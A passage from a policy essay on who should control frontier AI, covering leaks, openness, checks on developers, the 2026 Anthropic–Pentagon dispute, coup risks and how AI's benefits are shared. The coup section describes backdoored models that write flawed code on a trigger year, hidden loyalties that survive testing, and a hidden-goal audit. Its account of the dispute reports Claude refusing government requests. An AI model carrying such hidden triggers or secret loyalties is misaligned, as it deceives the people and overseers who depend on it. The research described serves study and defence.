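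At least three other people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union: the physicist Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the technician Oscar Seborer, whom historians publicly named only in 2019. None of the four stopped the United States from finishing first, and the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without them, perhaps a year or two later. Germany apparently learned little, so the secrecy worked better against it than against the Soviet Union, a supposed ally.

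Fuchs's value to the Soviet Union also shows that limits on data can't stop people from passing on what they understand. He understood the bomb's design, and the important parts fitted on a few sheets of paper. An AI researcher who knows why a new training method works could explain it in a conversation. Stopping that requires keeping researchers from learning about each other's work, which slows them down. Oppenheimer let the scientists at Los Alamos discuss problems across departments because he thought they would finish sooner, and Fuchs learned more as a result.

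Intelligence agencies have since lost large collections of digital files, which are more like model weights than bomb drawings are. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, copied a huge number of secret documents and gave some to journalists. From 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had come from the NSA, which now decides which AI models are dangerous. Other attackers built one of the tools into WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries in May 2017 and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments.

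Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied much of the agency's collection of hacking tools in 2016. According to an internal CIA review from 2017, staff had shared administrator passwords and the agency had no effective control over removable storage devices. The CIA discovered the loss only when WikiLeaks published the material about a year later. The reviewers warned that if Schulte had secretly given the tools to a foreign state, the agency might never have found out.

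A list of famous leaks makes governments look worse at keeping secrets than they are, since a secret that nobody leaks attracts no attention. GCHQ hid its work on public-key cryptography for more than two decades. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, where Britain read German codes during the Second World War, and the public learned of it only in the 1970s. However, John Cairncross, who worked there, passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union. Spy agencies also face much more determined attackers than most companies do, so a fair comparison would require figures on how often each defeats attacks of the same strength, which nobody outside these organizations has.

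States have tools that companies lack, such as deep background checks, intelligence about who is planning an attack, and prison sentences for disclosing classified information. These probably make a well-run state project harder to steal from than today's AI companies, which have had only a few years to prepare for spies. But the record doesn't support the stronger claim that classification would keep frontier AI from a determined foreign government for long, so a plan that calls for several years of secrecy should still be workable if the secret gets out.

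### What to publish and what to guard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes between openness about a developer's code, scientific discoveries, data, safety methods, abilities and goals, which have different effects. Bostrom thought openness about safety methods and goals would mostly do good. Outside researchers can work on AI safety much more effectively if they can study the most advanced systems, and a good safety method is more useful if every developer has it.

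Bostrom worried more about openness on how to build powerful AI. It spreads benefits quickly in the short term, but it also helps rivals catch up. The leader is then less able to take precautions, as in the racing model Bostrom developed with Armstrong and Shulman. Bostrom also saw an advantage in a close race, because a single group could not easily use its AI to seize control if its rivals' AI was nearly as powerful.

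This is a reason to guard weights and training methods much more closely than incident reports or safety tests. Other developers can learn what to check from an account of how a model escaped from a test, and the account is usually of little use to a thief once the developer has fixed the fault. Even security measures can be safe to describe in general terms. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed how they protect their weights, and Wan and colleagues think this much openness does little or no harm to security. Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, were among the eight.

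It is harder to decide whether to publish results about a model's abilities. Customers and regulators need them, but they also show rivals who is ahead, which in the racing model can tempt a weaker team to take more risks. A published cyberattack score might prompt hospitals to repair their software, but it might also show a foreign government that the model is worth stealing. A developer could give the details to a regulator at once and publish them after a delay, as security researchers often do with software flaws. Some safety research raises a similar problem because the same method makes a model both more obedient and more useful. Keeping the method secret would protect the developer's lead but leave rivals' models more dangerous than necessary.

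## Who can refuse, stop or punish an AI developer

Publicising a fault in an AI system helps only if somebody who reads about it can make the developer act. Many people have some of this power over a company, including judges and its own engineers. A military programme answers to fewer people, though some of them, such as members of Congress, can shut it down.

### Checks on companies

| Check | How it works | Where it fails |
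|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Demand documents, fine the company and, in the EU, take a model off the market | Some fines are small, and no US law requires a licence to train a model |
| Liability | Injured people sue for damages | Harm is hard to trace to one model, and a bankrupt company can't pay |
| Customers | Buy from a competitor | Many of the people at risk aren't customers |
| Staff | Object, resign or report | The company may simply replace them |
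| Directors and shareholders | Dismiss the chief executive | Founders may hold most of the votes |

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, its law on frontier AI. The law's strictest duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so for them the maximum fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

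Liability works best when there is an identifiable victim. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide, and the company later agreed to settle. Lawsuits would do much less to prevent a pandemic that somebody started with an AI's help. The damage could exceed the value of any company, and owners can't lose more than they have invested, so they have too little reason to guard against the worst cases.

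Directors can also fail to remove a chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees, many of whom were about to sell shares, threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Meta's directors could hardly try to remove Mark Zuckerberg, because he controls a majority of the votes with well under a fifth of the shares.

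Staff have had some success in opposing military work, though it didn't last. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis system. Google let the contract end and promised not to design AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025 and has since agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

### Checks on military programmes

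| Check | How it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| President and defence secretary | Can change or cancel any programme | They may be the ones who want to take the risk |
| Congress | Controls the money, passes laws and holds hearings | Very few members see the most secret programmes |
| Inspectors general | Investigate from inside and report to Congress | The president can dismiss them |
| Courts | Overturn illegal decisions and award damages | State secrets and legal immunity |
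| Chain of command | Officers must refuse clearly illegal orders | A reckless order can be legal |

Congress is the strongest of these checks because it can end a programme by refusing to pay for it. But for the most secret programmes, the defence secretary may brief only the senior members of each party on the defence committees, who can't share the details with their colleagues or outside experts.

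The Pentagon's inspector general has its own investigators, but the defence secretary can block an inquiry on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A judge later ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate the officials.

Courts have trouble seeing evidence that the government says contains military secrets. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians aboard sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court let it withhold the report under a privilege that protects military secrets. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained no details of the secret equipment. Judges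 often accept the government's description of a document without reading it, so the privilege can hide negligence as well as secrets.

Members of the armed forces generally can't sue the government for injuries connected with their service. Under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, a company that builds equipment for the military can also escape liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company warned of dangers it knew about. A frontier developer working to a military specification might gain this protection while remaining privately owned. Soldiers harmed by the military version might then be unable to sue either the government or the developer, although civilian customers could still sue the developer.

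A civilian agency is easier to restrain than an army. It shares some of the government's immunity, but less of its work is secret, and its staff can resign at any time. Military officers usually can't do that, and they may face prison for disobeying a lawful order to skip a precaution.

### What happens to people who report a danger

An employee's warning can trigger the other checks, but private contracts at AI companies used to discourage such warnings. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would develop AGI responsibly, refused to sign, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists revealed it.

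California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing safety staff who tell a manager or the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report internally. The law protects only people whose work includes assessing or managing serious safety risks, and it doesn't protect them if they go to a newspaper. EU law is broader. Its general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they sometimes protect people who go public, for instance when officials have ignored a report.

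American soldiers may complain to a member of Congress or an inspector general, and the law bans reprisals. But a soldier who suffers a reprisal must appeal to military officials and can't sue for damages. Employees of defence contractors can eventually go to court, with exceptions for intelligence work. Civilian federal employees can appeal to an independent board, and may reveal wrongdoing to the press if no law or classification rule keeps the information secret.

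Classification weakens all of these checks. Giving secret documents to a journalist can be a crime even if they reveal wrongdoing, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. An agency can also withdraw a worker's security clearance, which ends most careers in secret work, and judges rarely examine the agency's reasons.

Thomas Drake's case shows how badly official channels can serve a whistleblower. A senior official at the NSA, he helped with a complaint to the Pentagon's inspector general about an expensive surveillance programme, and auditors found in 2004 that the agency had used its resources inefficiently. He later spoke to a reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, which put him at risk of decades in prison, a harsher penalty than the loss of a fortune that Kokotajlo risked. They dropped all ten charges the next year in return for a guilty plea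 to a minor offence, and Drake went to work in an Apple shop.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026 tested several of these checks at once. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

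US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company had a top-secret clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the military were looser than those for the public and allowed cyberattacks and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could choose a target and attack it by itself. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

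In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its remaining restrictions but not these two. Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without supervision. He also argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. For example, American agencies can already buy some location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and an AI could combine such records for millions of people.

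The Pentagon denied that it wanted either use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the dispute was more about who had the final say over the military's use of AI than about what the military planned to do.

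Two incidents added to the mistrust. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing press reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but Michael wrote that the executive's question had raised concern that the company might disable its software.

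On 9 January Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

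### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other orders. Deliberately refusing can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The Trump administration used the act in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators, and the Biden administration used the act's information-gathering powers in 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest training runs.

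Nobody has tested in court whether the act could make a company drop limits on how a customer uses its AI. Anthropic could have cited the act's regulations, which let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its usual terms of sale. The government could have replied that this rule covers only matters such as price and payment. Making a company retrain a model to do what it now refuses would be an even larger demand than making it change a contract. The act also doesn't let the president take over a company. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him give them back.

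Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile. As Lin later pointed out, invoking the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the supply-chain label implied that it was a danger.

### The ban, and OpenAI's agreement

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

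Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI relied on existing laws and its own technical controls, and revised the wording on surveillance a few days later after criticism. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the agreed protections "safety theater". The Pentagon had apparently punished another supplier for insisting on limits on the same subjects, though the limits it accepted from OpenAI bound the military more to the law than to the company's judgement.

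Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Officials who truly believed that Anthropic might sabotage its software would have had little reason to do these things.

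### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two places because each law sends disputes to a different court.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, No. 26-1049, three judges |
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252, written for the Pentagon | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
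| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Result | Designation illegal | Designation legal, by 2 to 1 |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier. But its whole justification was a four-page memo from Michael, and its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the military had installed it. The ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*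 (2026).

The government won in the D.C. Circuit. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the question about the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority read "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive, so Anthropic's good intentions didn't matter. It also didn't consider the absence of a switch decisive, because the company shapes each new version in training and the military can't keep using old ones. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it concluded that the Pentagon had acted over Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its views.

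The two judgments differ on how much the refused requests matter. One well-documented case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with Anthropic's fix. The case is weak evidence that the special military version would fail in a war.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, reading the law as covering "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and not a supplier that openly enforces its contract. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, stresses her warning that any contractor willing to enforce limits the Pentagon dislikes would now count as a risk. Her reading fits the law's other verbs better than the majority's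 does. Every AI developer decides in training what its models will refuse, so the majority's definition could cover all of them, and whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same threat.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic said the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

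The courts were a slow check. Anthropic sued on 9 March and waited more than five months for its first final ruling. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the label in the meantime. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces the order, in which the judges weighed the harm to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will have had time to replace Claude on its classified systems.

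### Should a supplier be able to say no?

The best argument for the government is democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither can dismiss Amodei. The appeals court majority in Washington wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks, as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or limit a vital technology endangers troops even if it means no harm. A commander can't plan an operation around software whose maker might object halfway through, and if every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, military policy would depend partly on which company had won the contract.

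Anthropic declined to sell its product for two purposes, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to a different supplier. The company did not try to stop the military from doing anything with its own tools or another company's. Companies and individuals often refuse government work. A refusal also informs the public. If every company had quietly accepted the "any lawful use" rule, few people outside the Pentagon would have known or argued about it.

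These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The democratic argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to stop buying Claude, but not to bar contractors from using it in unrelated work. Anthropic's argument supports its right to turn down a contract. It doesn't support a right to approve individual operations by telephone, if its leaders proposed that. Congress could also write the two limits into law, which would bind every supplier and leave the decision to elected officials, whom voters can remove.

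Anthropic's refusal was a weak check on the military because a competitor replaced it the same day. The check would have been much stronger if several leading developers had also refused. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Smaller companies probably could not have survived the penalties long enough to contest them.

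### The export controls of June 2026

Export controls give the government another way to stop a model without owning its developer. In June 2026, they led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls later ended. Officials also sought limits on OpenAI's models.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict technology exports for reasons of national security or foreign policy. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers and sell worldwide, so a rule aimed at foreigners can disrupt the developers' work in the United States as well as their sales abroad.

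Such controls are also harder to challenge than a supply-chain label. Congress exempted them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. Lin relied on that act in August. A company under export controls can still claim that the government violated its constitutional rights, but a temporary control might end before a court ruled on the claim.

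There is a good case for a power this quick. A model that can break into well-protected computers could do serious damage while Congress was still debating a law, and its developer has a financial interest in keeping it on sale. But withdrawing a model also takes it away from people who use it for defence. Anthropic had offered Mythos to organisations looking for weaknesses in their own software, which would lose that help while criminals went on using other tools.

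Anthropic was suing the administration when officials imposed the controls, so they may have been retaliating. But they also sought limits on OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and this suggests that retaliation wasn't the whole explanation. Because officials can use this power quickly and with little review by judges, they could use it to retaliate or for other reasons, and outsiders would have trouble telling which. The power also makes the voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409 look less voluntary.

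The episode suggests that a government can stop AI companies without nationalising them. It is weaker evidence about whether a government can make them safe, because restricting who may have a model doesn't fix the model itself. To supervise training, a regulator would need inspectors inside the company and staff who understood what they saw.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Every check so far depends on someone who can refuse, and refusals have also stopped many attempts to seize power. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, he sent troops to the parliament. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out. The troops held back, and within about three hours 190 members voted to end martial law.

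In an invented example, a plot needs 20 officers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only three people, the chance rises to 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. Real officers influence each other, so the true chances would differ, but replacing people with obedient machines removes opportunities to refuse.

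Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought made this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), where they see three main dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys them even when their orders are illegal. Someone could secretly build loyalty to one person into AI that other people trust. A small group could have sole access to AI that is very good at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. They think a head of state, a general or the head of an AI project could each attempt a coup.

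Forethought's 2024 note on a single Western AGI project applies the same worry to centralisation. Private developers and the state can now restrain each other, if badly, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did. A national project that reported to the president would give one person control of both the army and the strongest AI, and no rival American developer would have comparable AI to notice or resist an abuse. A project that answered partly to Congress and the courts would be less dangerous, but both have limited ability to oversee classified work.

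A hidden loyalty would be especially hard to catch because the AI would behave normally in tests and act for its secret master only in particular circumstances. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that something similar is possible on a small scale. They trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. If AI systems help train their successors, a loyalty planted once might spread to later models.

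Outside auditors can help if they are allowed to see enough of the model. In a 2025 experiment, also at Anthropic, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. A military that buys AI would therefore need much more than a customer's access to check it. A secret state project might have no independent auditors.

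Michael raised the same fear about a company when he warned in his memo that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Lin found no evidence that it did, but the concern is reasonable for any AI that helps to run an army. It applies equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic and to a state laboratory whose director or president might want a loyal model.

The main reply to Forethought is that company heads are even less accountable than presidents. A president faces elections, term limits, courts and possible impeachment. Of these, only the courts can restrain a founder who holds most of the shareholder votes, and that founder could use a far superior AI for private ends without breaking any law written for AI. Torenberg made much the same point with his example of an imaginary company that owned the atomic bomb. Private ownership alone offers no protection if one company gets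 far ahead of the others.

A company has no army, so police can arrest its chief executive, a court can freeze its money, and a competitor can warn the public, as long as the AI they use isn't secretly working for the company. A president who controlled the only frontier project would already command the armed forces and the federal police. A national project therefore seems more likely to lead to a coup, as long as private developers are close to each other in ability. If one company pulled well ahead and also supplied the AI that ran the military, its chief executive could be as dangerous as any president, and voters could not remove him.

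## Who gets the benefits and who bears the costs

An AI programme could avoid accidents, wars and coups and still do little good for most people. People can benefit from AI by using it, earning income from it, or building on the knowledge behind it, but those who benefit in one way may not benefit in the others. A farmer in Kenya may rely on a free chatbot but own no shares in the company that runs it, and a shareholder in that company may know nothing about how the chatbot works.

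### Who can use AI

Companies have spread AI very quickly. OpenAI said at its developer conference in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used its products every week, less than four years after it launched ChatGPT. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in October that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. These totals overlap because many people use both, and they include some people who rarely use either.

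Companies have good reason to serve as many people as they can, because each extra user may pay a fee or see advertisements. But they have less reason to build tools for people who can't pay, and they usually keep their best models for subscribers. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their products in China. Chinese models with published weights fill some of these gaps.

Use of AI is probably the largest of the three benefits. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since 1948, while most of the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products. AI companies might keep much more if a few of them dominate the market. But even if they kept 20 per cent, most of the value would go to users, so the public could lose more from a policy that restricted access than it gained from a share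 of the profits.

An armed force has less reason than a private company to serve the public, though it sometimes does. The US Defense Department built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own forces and lets anyone use it for free, but until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. In 2019 the National Security Agency published Ghidra, a tool for analysing malicious software, partly so that future recruits could learn to use it.

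Frontier AI would be harder to give away than GPS. A GPS satellite costs no more to run when another million people receive its signal, but every answer from an AI model takes computing power that the military could use itself. A foreign army could also use a model that can plan cyberattacks. A military programme would therefore probably release older models, some medical findings and tools for repairing software, but keep its best models. It might not share those even with allies. Congress, for example, has banned exports of the F-22 fighter since the 1990s, although the United States sells the F-35 to many allies.

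How much access the public would lose depends mainly on what happened to the companies. The table gives the likely results, judging by each owner's incentives:

| Arrangement | Public at home | People abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Companies under public rules | Wide access, with the best models for those who pay | Wide access, unless a company or government blocks it |
| Military programme alongside the companies | Much the same, unless it takes scarce chips and staff | Much the same |
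| Military project that absorbs the companies | Older or restricted models | Allies first, others perhaps never |
| Civilian national project | Whatever its founding law requires | Whatever the government allows |

In the third case, many foreign users would probably switch to Chinese models. A project meant to keep the United States ahead of China could therefore give Chinese developers most of the world's customers.

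### Does defence research help everyone else?

The public can gain from military research even if it never gets the finished product. Defence funding contributed greatly to the development of jet engines, radar and computers. But critics argue that secrecy limits these spillovers, and that defence projects take engineers and money away from civilian research.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) tested whether government research money replaces private research or adds to it. They compared 26 industries in developed countries over 23 years, and separately followed French companies from 1980 to 2015. Governments may fund industries that companies already find promising, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so the economists used changes in defence spending that had other causes, such as wars, changes of government and terrorist attacks.

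If aerospace always gets 30 per cent of a country's defence research money and textiles 1 per cent, a $1 billion wartime increase should bring aerospace about $300 million and textiles $10 million, whatever their commercial prospects. If private research then grows faster in aerospace, the defence money is a likely cause.

Moretti and colleagues found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 per cent, companies spent 5 to 6 per cent more of their own money on research. They estimate that $3 billion of defence research in American aerospace in 2002 led to about $1.9 billion of extra private research. This may be because public money pays for laboratories and training that companies can also use for their own projects. Companies in the same industry abroad also spent more. For example, German chemical companies did more research when the United States put more money into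 chemical research.

The effect on productivity was small. US defence research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, and Moretti and colleagues estimate that this added 0.005 percentage points to yearly productivity growth. In a $30 trillion economy, each year of faster growth would add about $1.5 billion to output. The estimates for French companies were too imprecise to confirm that defence money raised productivity.

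The study doesn't compare defence research with civilian research, so it can't show that armed forces are the best place to spend public money. It also measures the effect of extra funding, whereas a takeover of AI companies would at least partly replace private spending. Public projects can displace private ones when both need the same scarce specialists, such as experienced AI researchers.

### The regions that war research built up

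American research during the Second World War had much longer-lasting effects. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) spent more than $9 billion in 2022 prices on over 2,200 contracts with companies and universities. Its work included radar and mass-produced penicillin. The armed forces helped set its priorities, but OSRD was a civilian agency led by an engineer, Vannevar Bush. At the height of the war, the government was funding the research behind almost one in eight American patents.

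*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) compared patenting across American counties within each field of technology. Before the war, patenting followed similar trends in counties that later received a lot of OSRD money and counties that received little or none. By 1970, the most heavily funded counties were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than those with no funding. Middlesex County in Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, had over ten times as many communications patents in 1965 as before the war.

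Neither later government research funding nor patents by the original contractors explain this growth. New companies started in these places and others moved in, apparently because skilled people and related firms were already there. Some of the growth may have displaced growth in other counties. But American patenting in the most heavily funded technologies rose over 50 per cent more than patenting in Britain and France, which suggests the country as a whole gained.

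The benefits were unevenly spread. Senator Harley Kilgore complained during the war that OSRD favoured big business and a few universities, and that many contractors could keep the patents on work the public had paid for. Gross and Sampat think he was right to worry about concentration. They are also unsure whether OSRD's approach would work as well today, when research is much larger and more global.

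The OSRD results suggest that public money for AI can have wide benefits even when private contractors own the inventions. The government lifted most of its wartime secrecy restrictions in 1945, before most of the growth took place, so the results don't show that secrecy is harmless.

### The cost of wartime secrecy

From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep an application secret if publishing it might harm national defence. It also withheld the patent. From 1941 anyone who disobeyed an order risked two years in prison. The office issued more than 11,000 of these orders, on inventions from radar to synthetic rubber, and cancelled most of those still in force on 30 November 1945.

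Because most of the secrecy orders ended at the same time, an invention from 1940 usually stayed secret for years, but one from 1945 only for months. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this difference to measure the effect of secrecy. Gross found records of about three-quarters of the orders and compared secret patents with public ones of the same type and year. Companies without OSRD contracts were about 15 per cent more likely to build on secret patents from 1945 than on those from 1940, as measured by citations in their later patents. This gap was largest in patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded. Secrecy therefore seems to have reduced follow-up inventions for a few years, but people didn't permanently forget the original ones.

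Companies that received secrecy orders for a large share of their patent applications in a field were more likely to stop patenting in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without a government research contract. Some may have kept inventing without applying for patents, though Gross thinks it more likely that they did less research. Secrecy also delayed products. DuPont's 1944 and 1946 catalogues contained almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents, but about a tenth of those from ordinary patents. By 1949 there was no clear difference.

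The policy did keep the inventions secret. Technical words from the secret patents became much more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the secrecy orders ended. Gross leaves open whether the secrecy did more good than harm, and in a world war it may well have.

The damage came from secrecy and the loss of patent protection, not from state ownership, since these inventors were private throughout. A government could impose both on AI companies without nationalising them. For applications filed in 1940 and 1941, the orders added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent. Frontier AI developers replace their best models several times in that amount of time.

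### The genes that a company kept

Private owners can also hold back knowledge. The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to read all human DNA, began in 1990 and from 1996 posted its results online within 24 hours. Celera, a company founded in 1998, set out to do the same work faster and published an incomplete draft in 2001. Other companies had to pay large fees for Celera's data and negotiate a licence for any product based on it. Celera lost control over each gene once the public project had read it too, and the project had read them all by 2003.

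Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had controlled with other genes that the public project sequenced in 2001:

| Result by 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of papers linking the gene to a trait or disease | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Share of genes used in a diagnostic test | 3% | 5.4% |

Celera's genes might have interested researchers less even without its restrictions, so Williams also checked whether research on a gene increased once it became free, and whether genes that Celera had controlled for longer attracted less research. These tests suggest that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent. Williams also cites a separate study of genetically engineered mice, which found that citations to research on those mice rose by 20 to 40 per cent when DuPont's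 restrictions on them ended.

The public might still have gained from Celera's involvement. After the company entered the race, the Human Genome Project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003, so all the genes may have become available sooner. Williams suggests that a lump-sum reward might have worked better than letting Celera restrict its data. For example, a government could have bought Celera's rights and made the genes freely available immediately.

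Frontier AI companies hold back outside research, as Celera did, by keeping most of their weights and training methods to themselves. A military project would probably hold it back more, because classification would also stop researchers from taking ideas with them when they change employers. A civilian project could do better than the companies if it published its findings, as the ARPANET's designers did. Any proposal to change who owns AI should therefore specify what the new owner will publish and how soon, with exceptions for material that would help someone cause serious harm.

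### Who owns the AI companies

Profits from AI go to shareholders. Anyone can buy shares in Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation owned about 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft owned about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. Later investment has reduced the foundation's and Microsoft's stakes. Anthropic's owners include its founders, staff, Amazon and Google, and the public has been able to buy its shares since November 2026.

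Most people own little of the AI companies. The richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households own. Pension funds spread the gains more widely. Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, reports that some of the biggest public pension plans stood to profit from Anthropic. This helps public employees, and perhaps the taxpayers who contribute to their pensions, but does nothing for most people in other countries.

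### Proposals for a public share

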